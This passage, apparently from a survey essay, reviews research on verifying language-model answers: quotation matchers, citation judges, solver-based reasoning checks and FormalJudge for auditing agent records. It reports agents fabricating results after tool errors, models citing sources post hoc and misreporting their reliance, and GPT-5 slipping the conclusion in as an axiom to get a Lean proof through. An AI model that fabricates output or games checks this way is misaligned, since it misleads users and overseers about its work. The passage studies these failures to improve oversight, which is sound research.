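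Two-thirds of the scenarios contained an error, which is probably far more than in ordinary use. If an agent made such errors in 5% of its answers, 50 out of 1,000 answers would contain one. The system would catch about 44 of these but also flag 38 of the 950 correct answers, so almost half of its warnings would be false. The planted errors were also the kinds the receipts were designed to expose, so detection rates may well be lower for mistakes that agents make on their own.

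### Whether the quotation exists

Whether a quotation counts as appearing in a document depends heavily on how strict the comparison is. *TenetBench* (2026), a test of how well models follow professional codes of ethics, uses a model as judge and makes it quote the part of an answer that breaks a rule. Of 1,343 such quotations, 62% matched the answer exactly, 288 differed only in formatting symbols, and 133 were shortened or reordered. The other 85, or about 6%, didn't appear in the answer at all. Requiring an exact match would therefore have rejected about five quotations that came from the answer for every invented one.

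Models also differ widely in how often they quote sources exactly. In *VetScore* (2026), which tests answers to veterinary questions, 93% of quotations from Gemini 3.1 Pro matched exactly, as did 80% from GPT-5.4 and 42% from Mistral Small 4, a smaller model. Most mismatches were formatting differences or accurate paraphrases.

Some approximate matchers are much cruder than Parseltongue's, which at least penalises a missing "not". The code in *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) labels a quotation "exact" if it is at least 80% similar to a whole passage. If the passage is "Revenue did not fall in the third quarter", a quotation that omits the "not" is about 95% similar, so it counts as exact despite meaning the opposite. But a perfect 50-character quotation from a 500-character passage scores at most 18% and counts as inaccurate, because the code compares it with the whole passage.

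*OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses whether research papers are original, splits each quotation into pieces and looks for them in the source. A piece counts as found if at least 60% of its words match. The score is

0.7 × (average match among the pieces found) + 0.3 × (share of pieces found)

and the system halves it if the pieces are far apart in the source. A quotation passes if it scores above 0.6. If one piece in ten matches perfectly and the other nine are inventions, the score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73, so by this formula the quotation passes. The average should include the pieces that the program failed to find.

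*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a more careful matcher than Parseltongue's. It ignores much the same small differences, and accepts an ellipsis only if the words on either side appear in the source in the same order. All of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed, as did at least 97% of those from most other large models, but only 69% of Claude Haiku 4.5's did. Inventing quotations is now a fairly small problem for strong models when they are given the source.

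### A genuine quotation, cut short

A quotation can pass even the strictest matcher and still mislead. Suppose clause 5 of the carrier's terms reads in full: "An express parcel arrives within two days of leaving, except on the islands, where it may take six." A customer on one of the islands asks when her parcel will arrive. The chatbot supports its rule with the quotation "An express parcel arrives within two days of leaving", which omits the exception for the islands.

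The quoted words are in clause 5, in that order and without a gap, so the match is exact. The chatbot then formalises them as before:

E → a ≤ s + 2

With s = 3 and E, the solver correctly concludes that a ≤ 5. But the whole clause contains two rules. If I means "the address is on an island", they are

(E and not I) → a ≤ s + 2

(E and I) → a ≤ s + 6

For this customer, only the second applies, and it gives a ≤ 9. The chatbot promised the parcel by 5 March, but the carrier may deliver it as late as 9 March.

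Requiring whole sentences would expose this cut, because the quotation would have to include the exception. That rule wouldn't help if the carrier had put the exception in clause 9. An ellipsis can also hide an exception in the middle of a sentence, though it at least shows the reader that something is missing. The matcher used by Zhang and colleagues would accept such a quotation as long as the remaining words were in order. Displaying the surrounding paragraph next to each quotation is probably the best simple remedy.

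### Whether the quotation supports the claim

Even a quotation that isn't misleadingly cut may support only part of a model's claim. Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens by having fourteen models answer 222 medical questions using sections from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, with a short quotation after every claim. A program checked whether each quotation was genuine, and another model judged whether each genuine quotation fully supported its claim.

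| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims with full support from genuine quotations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

Claude Opus 5's quotations nearly always supported part of the claim but left out a detail, so its low score does not mean that it invented most of its claims. In one answer, it wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from the twelfth week. The quotation supported the dose and the purpose but not when to start. When Zhang and colleagues searched the sections the model had read for the missing details, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%. Simply asking the model for quotations that support every point raised its original score from 37.1% to 54.0%.

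Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported 59% of its claims under 25 words but only 28% of those with 35 words or more. Writing claims in a formal language might help, because it can split a long sentence into separate facts. If each fact must have its own quotation, a quotation about the dose can't count as support for "start week = 12".

The judge in this experiment received only the question, the claim and the quotation, so it could detect that the quotation lacked a starting date, but not that the guideline continued with an exception. It would probably have approved the parcel quotation too, unless the customer had mentioned the island.

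### Letting a second model judge

Supporters of grounding checks can reply that the judge should read more of the source. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested this with American legal citations, which often give the exact page that supports a statement. Verma replaced either the whole case or just the page number in real citations. Fourteen model configurations then read the cited text and decided whether it supported the statement.

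| Judge, on court opinions | Wrong cases caught | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |

The judges almost always rejected an unrelated case, but often accepted a page on the right topic that didn't support the statement. Telling them explicitly to look for support on the cited page helped, but also caused more false alarms. Some of the misses may be due to errors in Verma's labels, since a neighbouring page can support the same point. Legal analysts checked a small sample of the court citations and agreed with 88% of the labels.

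If ten out of 100 citations pointed to the wrong page, such a judge, using GPT-5.4 with reasoning, would flag about six of the ten, along with 12 of the 90 valid ones. Of the 82 citations it accepted, four would be wrong, so the error rate would fall from 10% to about 5%. That improvement is worthwhile, but two out of three warnings would be false. Newer models would probably do better.

A judge of this kind can accept a quotation that doesn't support the claim, so it is not sound in the strict sense, unlike an exact matcher, which accepts a quotation only if the words are in the document. The judge's error rate depends on the subject and the prompt. Judges also differ in strictness. In the medical experiment, the main judge found full support for 37.8% of Claude Opus 5's claims with genuine quotations, while another judge, Grok 4.3, found it for 29.6%. Two human annotators agreed with the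 main judge on about 90% of a sample.

Bouyamourn (2023), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*, proposes a more ambitious guarantee, which involves discarding every sentence that doesn't paraphrase something in the model's evidence. This would rule out ungrounded statements if a program could recognise paraphrases perfectly. But here too, if a fallible model judges the paraphrases, the method can only estimate whether each sentence is grounded.

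It makes sense to use both checks and to label their results separately. Verma shows a court filing that cites a real case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, for a sentence that appears nowhere in the opinion. Exact matching catches this with certainty, so there is no need to rely on a model judge, which might accept the quotation because its topic fits. The model judge can then examine the quotations that pass exact matching, and its results can carry a label such as "a model considers this supported".

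### Whether the model relied on the source

A genuine quotation can fully support a claim and still have had nothing to do with why the model made it, just as a valid argument can. The model may have answered from memory and then searched for a passage to cite.

For *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) had Command R+, a model designed to cite sources, answer a question from several passages. They then copied a few words of its answer into a passage it hadn't cited and asked again. When the new answer repeated the copied words, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if that passage was random and 57% of the time if it was relevant to the question.

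Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a comparison without the copied words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model cited the cartoon instead, although the article was still there. The model switched its citation in this way for 14% and 15% of claims on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9% on a third, and 3% on a set of questions about other web pages. Three models trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better.

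The test shows that a few matching words can be enough for the model to cite a passage. It doesn't prove that the model ignored the original article. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the altered passage does contain the words of the claim, so citing it could be a clumsy way of following instructions.

A more direct approach is to remove a source and see whether the answer changes. *ProvenAI* (2026) tried this on a question about whether two film-makers had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited exactly the right two documents out of ten. But removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the citations, while removing one of the two cited documents had little effect.

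Asking a model what it relied on works badly. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven leading models questions along with a user's suggested answer, and asked them to state what their answer relied on. A suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present, but gave it at most once in four attempts when the suggestion was absent. Nine of the models reported relying on influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini reported relying on 71% of them, but also on 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

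Before training on the results of such removal tests, the small model Qwen3-8B almost never credited an influential suggestion. After training, it missed 14% of influential suggestions and wrongly credited 14% of those that had no influence. Knowing whether a suggestion influenced the answer is useful for a reader who wants a second opinion, because a model that agrees with her only because she suggested the answer adds no evidence. But the model's statement is still a prediction about its own behaviour, so Zhou and colleagues recommend removal tests for high-stakes uses.

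Removal tests require many extra runs, such as 40 for ten sources with four attempts each. They can also miss a source that the model used. If the warehouse log and the driver's handset both give 3 March, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so the test would show no reliance on either.

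## Experiments on contradiction and invalid inference

A model can give a source for every claim and still contradict itself or draw a conclusion that its claims don't support. Since 2023, several research systems have tried to catch these faults with the same method as AWS's checks, in which a language model translates the text into a formal language and a solver checks the logic.

### Handing the logic to a solver

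*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) has a language model translate each logic problem into one of four formal languages, and a solver for that language works out the answer. If the solver returns an error message, for example about a badly formed formula, the model uses it to correct the translation. Across five sets of problems, Logic-LM scored 18.4% higher on average than having the model reason step by step in English. For one type of problem, it borrowed its notation from SatLM, another 2023 system, in which the model writes constraints for a solver.

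In *LINC*, Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) tested a similar design. One of their tests was ProofWriter, a large set of artificial puzzles with rules such as "If something is big then it visits the rabbit". GPT-4 with a solver answered 98.3% of these correctly, a score 26% higher than when it reasoned in English. When the models wrote the same kind of formulas but worked out the answer themselves, they did no better than when they answered straight away, so the gain came from the solver and not from the notation alone.

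The advantage disappeared on FOLIO, a set of problems that experts wrote in more natural English. GPT-4 scored 72.5% with the solver and 75.3% without it, a difference small enough to be chance. One reason is that a solver uses only the facts it is given. Given that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry read *Walden*, it couldn't conclude that Harry gained knowledge, because the formulas didn't include the fact that Harry was a person. The solver's "true" and "false" answers were right more often than those GPT-4 gave when reasoning in English, but the solver returned "uncertain" too often.

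Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a language model as the checker instead. They showed ChatGPT pieces of reasoning, half of which human annotators had found faulty, and asked whether each was correct. It judged almost all of them correct, so it was right only 52% of the time. They then had the model writing the reasoning number its premises and name the ones each step used. The checker saw one step at a time, with only the premises named for that step. Accuracy rose to 69%, though the checker still missed almost half of the faulty reasoning.

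An example from Ling and colleagues shows why a correct answer is weak evidence of valid reasoning. The question is how much more likely a die is to land above 3 than to land on an even number twice in a row. The correct calculation is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. GPT-3.5 got both probabilities wrong and wrote 1/3 − 1/12, which also equals 1/4. When Ling and colleagues discarded reasoning that failed their check, the final answers became slightly less accurate, partly because some of the faulty reasoning had reached the right answer.

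### How VeriCoT checks a step

VeriCoT, which Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, developed at the University of Pennsylvania and AWS, checks reasoning one step at a time with a solver. A language model formalises each step, and the solver compares it with the statements that VeriCoT has already accepted:

1. If the model can't express the step in the formal language after several attempts, VeriCoT labels it untranslatable.
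2. If the accepted statements entail that the step is false, VeriCoT labels it a contradiction.
3. If they entail that the step is true, VeriCoT accepts it.
4. Otherwise, the model looks for a supporting premise in the question, the source document or common sense. The premise has to be consistent with the accepted statements and, together with them, entail the step. If the model finds no such premise, VeriCoT labels the step ungrounded.

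In the paper's main example, a user asks whether Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023. The user gives Charlie's year of birth and says that he lives with his parent, Bob. According to the source document, a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with their parent.

| Step in the model's reasoning | Premise that supports it | Where the premise comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | the same statement | question |
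| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. | age ≤ current year − year of birth | common sense |
| A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies. | under 21 and lives with a parent → qualifies | source document |
| So Charlie qualifies in 2023. | no new premise needed | |

Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the common-sense premise entails the claim about Charlie's age. The document's rule entails the narrower rule in the third row, because anyone who is 18 or younger is also under 21. The conclusion then follows from what VeriCoT has already accepted. If the model had concluded that Charlie doesn't qualify, VeriCoT would have reported a contradiction.

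Feng and colleagues say that VeriCoT would also report a contradiction if the model had written "Charlie is at most 15". This is a mistake, because the premise about age sets only an upper limit. The formulas allow Charlie to be ten, so "at most 15" is consistent with them but doesn't follow from them, and the algorithm should label it ungrounded. A contradiction would also require a lower limit, such as the premise that a person's age is at least the current year minus their year of birth, minus one, which would make Charlie at least 17.

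Something similar happens in one of the paper's real examples, a ProofWriter puzzle about animals. The model wrote that the mouse eats the tiger and that "no other eating relationships exist". This is false, because the puzzle says that the rabbit eats the dog. But VeriCoT labelled the claim ungrounded, because no earlier step had required the fact about the rabbit, so it wasn't among the accepted statements. The contradiction check covers only those statements, so a claim can contradict the source document without triggering it.

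VeriCoT's result also depends on the order of the steps. If the chatbot's reasoning about the parcel started with the carrier's terms and later mentioned the tracking page, VeriCoT would accept "by 5 March" and label "on 7 March" a contradiction, even if the tracking page was right. But it leaves the contradictory step out of the accepted statements, which prevents explosion without a paraconsistent logic.

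A bigger weakness is that the model supplies the premises. In the first row of the table, the premise is identical to the step. This is harmless there because the premise is stated in the question, but the solver can't check that. If the chatbot guessed that the parcel went by express, and the model then gave "the parcel went by express" as a premise, the solver would accept the guess, because the premise would entail the step and be consistent with everything else.

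To guard against this, VeriCoT can use a language model to judge whether a document supports the premises taken from it and whether common-sense premises are acceptable. Trust in the premises therefore still depends on a model's judgment. In a test on biomedical questions, the judge found support for 87.3% of the document premises, so an answer that rests on several of them may well include one without support.

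### Verified answers and the rest

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on ProofWriter, biomedical questions from the BioASQ competition, and questions about American tax law from the SARA dataset. The pass rate is the share of answers in which every step passed. Precision is the share of those answers that were correct. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

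| Test | Pass rate | Precision | Correct among all answers | Correct among answers that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | 79% |

On all three tests, verified answers were correct more often than unverified ones, but most answers went unverified. An application that showed only verified answers to the tax questions would answer about 15 of every 100. About two of those answers would be wrong, and it would withhold about 67 correct ones.

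The check works well on ProofWriter, where the gap between verified and unverified answers is 33 percentage points. On BioASQ, the gap is only about four points, which could easily be chance, since about 86 of the 340 answers passed. Only about 56 answers passed on SARA, so the eight-point gap there is not very firm evidence either. The method unsurprisingly does best on artificial puzzles, where every relevant rule is in the text and easy to translate.

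The pass rates are low partly because one bad step makes the whole answer fail. Long explanations therefore fail more often than short ones, even when each step is equally likely to be correct.

Without searching for premises, VeriCoT verified only 3.3% of the ProofWriter answers, about 13 out of 400, and all of them were correct. With the search, the pass rate was nearly fourteen times as high and precision was six points lower. The higher pass rate seems worth the loss in precision, although the search also allows a model to justify a guess by restating it.

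Precision here measures only whether the final answer is correct, so reasoning like GPT-3.5's about the die would count as a success if it somehow passed. Feng and colleagues don't compare VeriCoT with less computationally demanding ways of selecting reliable answers, such as keeping only those a model gives on every attempt. Newer models would probably translate more steps successfully, which would raise the pass rate. They would also answer more questions correctly without a check, so checking would add less.

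### Rewriting the reasoning until it passes

VeriCoT's labels can also help a model revise its reasoning. Feng and colleagues showed Claude the faults in each failed answer and asked for a new version.

| Test | Pass rate before → after | Precision before → after | Correct among all answers before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% → 60.1% | 94.1% → 90.1% | 75.8% → 74.1% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% → 33.4% | 84.3% → 86.3% | 81.4% → 82.0% |
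| SARA | 15.2% → 25.2% | 87.0% → 85.5% | 80.0% → 81.4% |

After revision, many more answers passed, but the number of correct answers barely rose. The revisions mostly made the reasoning easier to verify, which can be worthwhile because a reader may want an argument she can follow as well as a correct answer. In the mouse puzzle, the model removed its false and unnecessary claim about eating, and the rest of the argument passed.

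A more worrying revision involved a question about whether a section of tax law applied to an employer. The model had written that "there might be jurisdictional implications". VeriCoT couldn't translate this because its formal language had no way to express possibility. The model deleted the sentence and the answer passed. The sentence may well have been irrelevant here, but such caveats are often the most useful part of legal advice, and revising answers to satisfy such a checker favors leaving them out.

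Training on verified reasoning had modest benefits. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on examples of Claude's reasoning. Its accuracy on ProofWriter stayed at about 47% when the examples were chosen at random, but rose to 51.1% when they had passed VeriCoT's checks. On BioASQ, accuracy was 79.7% with verified examples and 78.5% with random ones. They then trained the model on pairs of answers to the same question, teaching it to prefer the one that passed. This raised its pass rate by about four points on each test but barely changed its accuracy.

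### Checking what an agent did

An agent's record needs a different kind of check, because the question is often whether the agent obeyed its instructions or admitted a failure. Developers usually have another language model read the record and judge it. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) object in *FORMALJUDGE* that this uses one unreliable system to supervise another. In their system, FormalJudge, a model answers small questions about the record, mostly with yes or no, and a solver combines the answers.

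In the paper's introductory example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and says that if she flies, her hotel booking must start on the day she arrives. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March. FormalJudge extracts these facts and tests two conditions:

- Budget: 450 + 300 ≤ 800, which is true.
- Dates: if she flies, check-in ≥ arrival, or 15 ≥ 16, which is false.

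The agent has to meet both conditions, so it fails. A model that judged the whole record at once might have overlooked the one-day mismatch. But the condition on dates is looser than the user's request. A hotel booking that started on 18 March would satisfy it and still leave her without a room for two nights. No solver could detect this from the formula alone.

FormalJudge uses ordinary software to read prices, dates and error codes where possible. A language model answers the remaining questions, seeing only the part of the record relevant to each one. The rules are written in Dafny, a programming language that allows a solver to prove that a program meets stated conditions.

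The system did best at detecting fabricated results. The test had 200 tasks in which an agent had to read a file and produce something from it. In one version of each task, the researchers broke the agent's tools or made them return the wrong content. For example, an agent had to summarise three ethical dilemmas from a briefing, but the tool returned an error instead of the text. The agent wrote a polished memo about three dilemmas anyway. FormalJudge extracted three facts and applied a simple rule:

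(tool error) and (substantive answer) and not (problem disclosed) → deceptive

Two model judges, one that gave its verdict directly and one that first reasoned step by step, called this agent honest. In another case, an agent had to report inflation figures for the United States and China from a file whose list of regions was empty, and it supplied figures for both countries. A different rule covers this case, because the file opened without an error and was on the right topic.

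The table shows how often each kind of judge agreed with the reference labels, averaged over records from seven agent models. Every judge used Claude Opus 4.5.

| Test | Model judge | Model judge that writes Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe behaviour | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| Following a user's constraints | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| Fabricated results | 65% | 75% | 94% |

Zhou and colleagues report an average improvement of 16.6% over model judges, but by the individual scores, FormalJudge is about 17.7 percentage points above the plain model judge. More than half of that gain comes from the test on fabricated results.

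With FormalJudge, a judge with 7 billion parameters also detected fabrication by an agent with 72 billion more than 90% of the time. Ordinary model judges did worse as the agents grew larger, falling from 78–85% on the smallest agent to 62–71% on the largest. This is probably because larger agents write more convincing memos, but a small model can still detect whether a tool returned an error.

### Proof and majority opinion

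The reference labels used to test FormalJudge came mainly from a vote among language models. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each judged every record three times, and the majority verdict was taken as the correct answer. FormalJudge's accuracy of 76% is therefore mainly a measure of how often it agreed with that majority, although Zhou and colleagues describe its verdicts as a matter of proof instead of opinion.

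As in AWS's checks, the proof covers only the solver's step. The evidence that the extracted facts and the rules are right is FormalJudge's agreement with other models. If all three voting models missed the same violation, FormalJudge would be marked wrong for catching it. Using a vote is reasonable when human labels are too expensive, but the experiment then can't show that FormalJudge avoids the weaknesses of model judges.

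An appendix gives a different account of the labels for the fabrication test, in which a record counted as deceptive if the tools were broken and the agent gave a substantive answer without mentioning the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with this labelling on 98.2% of a sample of 100 records. These labels are more objective than a vote, but the definition is almost word for word the rule that FormalJudge applies. The other judges had to work out what counted as deceptive, so part of FormalJudge's 94% probably comes from having the right definition.

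The solver may contribute very little to FormalJudge's advantage over the judge that writes Python. Zhou and colleagues attribute that advantage to Dafny's ability to prove that something holds in every case, while Python can only test particular cases. But once the facts are fixed, there is only one case, so any programming language gives the same result for "error and answer and not disclosed". The improvement more likely comes from asking good small questions (15 in the fabrication test) and combining the answers with a fixed rule. The researchers could test this by giving the same questions and rules to an ordinary Python program. If it scored as well, developers could have most of the benefit without formal proof.

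FormalJudge also isn't fully immune to persuasion, although the paper says it is. An agent's wording can't change a solver's result or an error code that ordinary software reads. But a language model decides whether the agent's final message disclosed a problem, and a cleverly worded message could mislead that model. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that most of the remaining errors come from the language models that split up the instructions and extract the facts.

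In a final experiment, agents that failed a safety check were shown the rule they had broken, written in Dafny, and tried again. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.7% to 99.8% in three rounds, while the best alternative that relied on prompting reached 85.5%. Precise feedback helps a capable model, but an agent that has read the rule knows exactly what to avoid, so the score is weak evidence of how it would behave in situations where nobody had written a rule.

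### Conditions left in English

Many rules contain words that nobody can define precisely. A website might remove any post that is both hateful and an immediate threat, but no formula captures "hateful". Oh, Stern and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, leave such words in English. In their system, Logitext, a person marks the clauses of a policy and writes only the connections between them in logic. One of their examples defines a disruptive message as

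C₁ and C₂ and (C₃ or C₄ or C₅)

Here C₁ means that the message is "addressed at a group", C₂ means that the group is defined by a trait such as nationality or race, and the last three clauses stand for bias, violence and genocide. A language model labels each clause true or false for a message, and a solver computes the result.

The solver can also help generate messages that fit the rule. It proposes a combination of clauses that would make a message disruptive, and a model writes a message to fit and checks that each clause holds. If the message doesn't fit after several attempts, the solver tries another combination. This helps test a moderation policy on every kind of message it is supposed to catch. GPT-5 alone missed more than 99% of the valid combinations in the policies that Oh and colleagues tested. A high miss rate is unsurprising for large policies. The example above has only seven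 valid combinations, but a policy with 22 clauses can have up to four million, too many to expect a model to write out.

Results on classifying messages and documents were mixed. In a rerun with 50 or 100 examples per task, Logitext beat ordinary prompting on seven of ten tasks, but its average score was slightly lower (62% against 64%) because it did much worse on two tasks. On one of these, classifying whether companies disclose how they certify their suppliers, it scored 33% against 72%. Oh and colleagues found that the model sometimes misjudged a single clause in a document that it classified correctly from the whole text.

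The effect of one such error depends on the logic around it. If a model wrongly labels a violent message as also showing bias, the verdict doesn't change, because either clause is enough. But if it wrongly labels the message as not directed at a group, the verdict flips. Breaking a judgement into parts makes errors easier to find, but it also prevents a model's overall impression from compensating for them.

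### Repairs that follow fixed rules

Ramírez and Alvarez (2026), in *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models*, instead made the formal language as small as possible. Their system, VFR-LLM, solves puzzles about order, such as which of seven books is newest. The language has little more than "before", "after" and "position", so that a small model on a laptop can write it. Each constraint comes with a supporting quote from the puzzle. If the model writes "A before B" but the quote means the opposite, a program swaps A and B without querying the model again. The solver then tries every possible order, of which there are at most 5,040.

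On 120 puzzles, Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, gave these results.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| The model answers directly | 31.7% |
| Majority of five answers | 28.3% |
| Translation and solver, without repairs | 27.5% |
| Translation, repairs and solver | 93.3% |

Adding a solver did not help by itself. Nearly all the improvement came from the repairs, which suggests that the model usually understood the puzzle but made mechanical errors in translating it. The comparison with direct answers favors translation, because the model had at least 1,024 tokens for a translation but only 128 for reasoning and answering directly. With more tokens for reasoning, it would probably have solved many more puzzles in English.

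A formal program can run even when it misstates the problem. After repairs, the solver could execute every translation by Gemma-3n-E4B, another small model, but only 37.5% of the answers were correct, because the translations often described a different puzzle from the one in the text.

Ramírez and Alvarez also measured what happens when the system rejects doubtful translations instead of repairing them. A strict filter accepted 25.8% of Qwen's translations, and nearly all of those led to correct answers. With repairs, 94.2% met the same standard, and 99.1% of those led to correct answers. A higher pass rate therefore doesn't have to reduce precision, although it did when VeriCoT searched for premises on ProofWriter. However, the filter compared each translation with the benchmark's own list of correct constraints, which a working system would not have.

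### What counts as success

The percentages in these experiments are hard to compare, because the researchers counted different things.

| System | What the researchers counted | What they compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Logic-LM and LINC | correct answers | an answer key |
| Step-by-step checking by ChatGPT | correct verdicts on reasoning | human annotators |
| VeriCoT | answers that passed, and how many were correct | an answer key |
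| FormalJudge | verdicts on agents | mainly a vote of three models |
| Logitext | correct classifications, and valid combinations found | an answer key and a solver |
| VFR-LLM | correct orders | an answer key |

Only Ling and colleagues had people judge whether the reasoning was valid, and their checker was a language model. None of the experiments with solvers measured how often reasoning that passed was valid, although catching invalid inferences is the main reason to use a solver. The closest figure is VeriCoT's 94.1% on ProofWriter, but it measures whether the answers were correct, not whether the reasoning was valid.

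One direct way to measure this is to plant errors in good reasoning, such as changing "by 5 March" to "by 4 March", and count how many the checker catches. Galitsky (2026), in *From Argumentation to Labeled Logic Program for LLM Verification*, did something similar with whole answers, adding details that didn't fit, such as an incompatible symptom. The checker he tested labels its facts and rules with time, source and certainty. On altered answers to general-knowledge questions, its best version scored 0.85, where 1 is perfect, and ordinary logic programming scored 0.62. But on patients' descriptions of their illnesses in their own words, the labelled version scored 0.33 and the ordinary one 0.39. Details picked at random are probably easier to spot than a conclusion that is one day out. The general-knowledge set also contained only about 20 altered answers in 1,000, so catching or missing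 a handful would change the score noticeably.

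## Experiments on translation into the formal language

A solver works only on formulas, so if a model mistranslates the English, the solver can validly prove something the English doesn't support. In the examples below, E and I stand for "express" and "island address" as before, and T stands for "the parcel arrives within two days".

| Error | What the source supports | What the model writes | What the solver can then prove |
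|---|---|---|---|
| mistranslated premise | E → T | T → E | A parcel that arrived within two days went by express. |
| invented premise | E → T | E → T, and E | This parcel arrives within two days. |
| omitted condition | (E and not I) → T | E → T | An express parcel to an island arrives within two days. |
| contradictory premises | T | T, and not T | anything at all |

The most extreme invented premise is the conclusion itself, since "T, therefore T" passes any check of the logic. Mistranslations include writing "some" for "every", swapping the two people in "Ann paid Bob", and dropping the words "year-over-year", as happened with Parseltongue's growth figures. Leaving out a whole premise usually does less harm than leaving out a condition. With fewer premises, a solver can prove fewer conclusions and tends to answer "unknown", whereas a rule without its exception lets it prove conclusions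 that the original text doesn't support.

These errors get past solvers fairly often. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) reports a manual audit of 50 reasoning steps that had passed a solver's entailment check. Of the translations, 46 were faithful, three were stronger than the English, and one changed the meaning. A stronger translation does little harm in a conclusion that the solver has proved, but it can do a lot of harm in a premise.

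### Proofs in Lean, in one stage or two

A model that has to produce a proof could cheat by adjusting the premises until the proof works. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, call this formalisation gaming and test whether models do it. They count any translation error that allows a proof a faithful translation would not, whether or not the error was deliberate.

One experiment tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, a set of multi-step logic questions. The models wrote their answers in Lean, a language whose checker verifies every step of a proof. For each problem, the model had to translate the English premises into axioms and then prove the conclusion, prove its negation, or answer "uncertain".

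At first the models translated each problem and proved the answer in one pass, under three sets of instructions. The first let the models choose which answer to prove. The second told them which answer to prove, and every problem was run with both "true" and "false", so a model that proved both had probably changed its translation to fit the assigned answer. The third also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough, and left out the worked example of admitting failure.

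Lean accepted 87–99% of the files, but a file could pass without containing a proof if the model answered "uncertain". Accuracy is better evidence. Models free to choose their answer were right in 94–98% of the cases where they answered "true" or "false". When told to prove a wrong answer, they mostly reported failure. On FOLIO, a model proved both "true" and "false" for 7 to 11 of the 203 problems, depending on the model and instructions, but most of these problems had contradictory premises. Excluding the faulty problems left at most four.

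Kim and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.5 judge the translations behind 124 wrong answers whose files Lean had accepted, and it found 95 of them faithful. If a translation is faithful and the proof is valid, the conclusion follows, so in those cases either the benchmark's answer was wrong or ambiguous, or the judge missed a translation error. The hint did have some effect, since the judge found an unfaithful translation behind 17 of 49 wrong answers with the hint and 12 of 75 without it. Kim and colleagues conclude that there was no systematic gaming, which seems right for the kinds of gaming they could detect.

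The results changed when Kim and colleagues split the work into two stages. The model first wrote the axioms and the conclusion, and a second request told it to add a proof without altering them. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 runs. Of the 105 cases they analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself in 59. In another 17 it was common knowledge that the premises didn't state, in 13 it was invented, and in 12 it introduced a contradiction. On problems where GPT-5 added axioms in some runs but not others, the runs with added axioms took an average of 2.06 attempts, against 1.31 for the rest, so it probably added them after failing to find a proof without them.

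This failure is easy to prevent. Only an instruction in the prompt "locked" the axioms, and the model returned the whole file, including the axioms. A program that kept the original axioms and took only the proof from the second reply would have rejected every proof that depended on an added axiom.

DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed its axioms in the second stage. Its errors were already in the translation, so there was no earlier version to compare them with. In one problem, a premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The argument needs a further premise, that those games took place in Tokyo. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion, although its reasoning included a note that this reading would make the theorem trivial. It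 answered "true", and the benchmark marked it correct. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, couldn't complete the proof and added the conclusion as an axiom, but then answered "uncertain". A score based only on answers would be higher for DeepSeek-R1's response, even though GPT-5's final answer was more honest.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only two models and two datasets, and that some of the key comparisons rest on a handful of cases. When they checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand, they found six errors that it had missed, as well as some false alarms. Unfaithful translations may also have gone unnoticed when the answer was correct. The two-stage design may have encouraged GPT-5's additions, because the model couldn't repair a poor translation later. They didn't test the models under stronger pressure to cheat.

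### What a contract leaves unsaid

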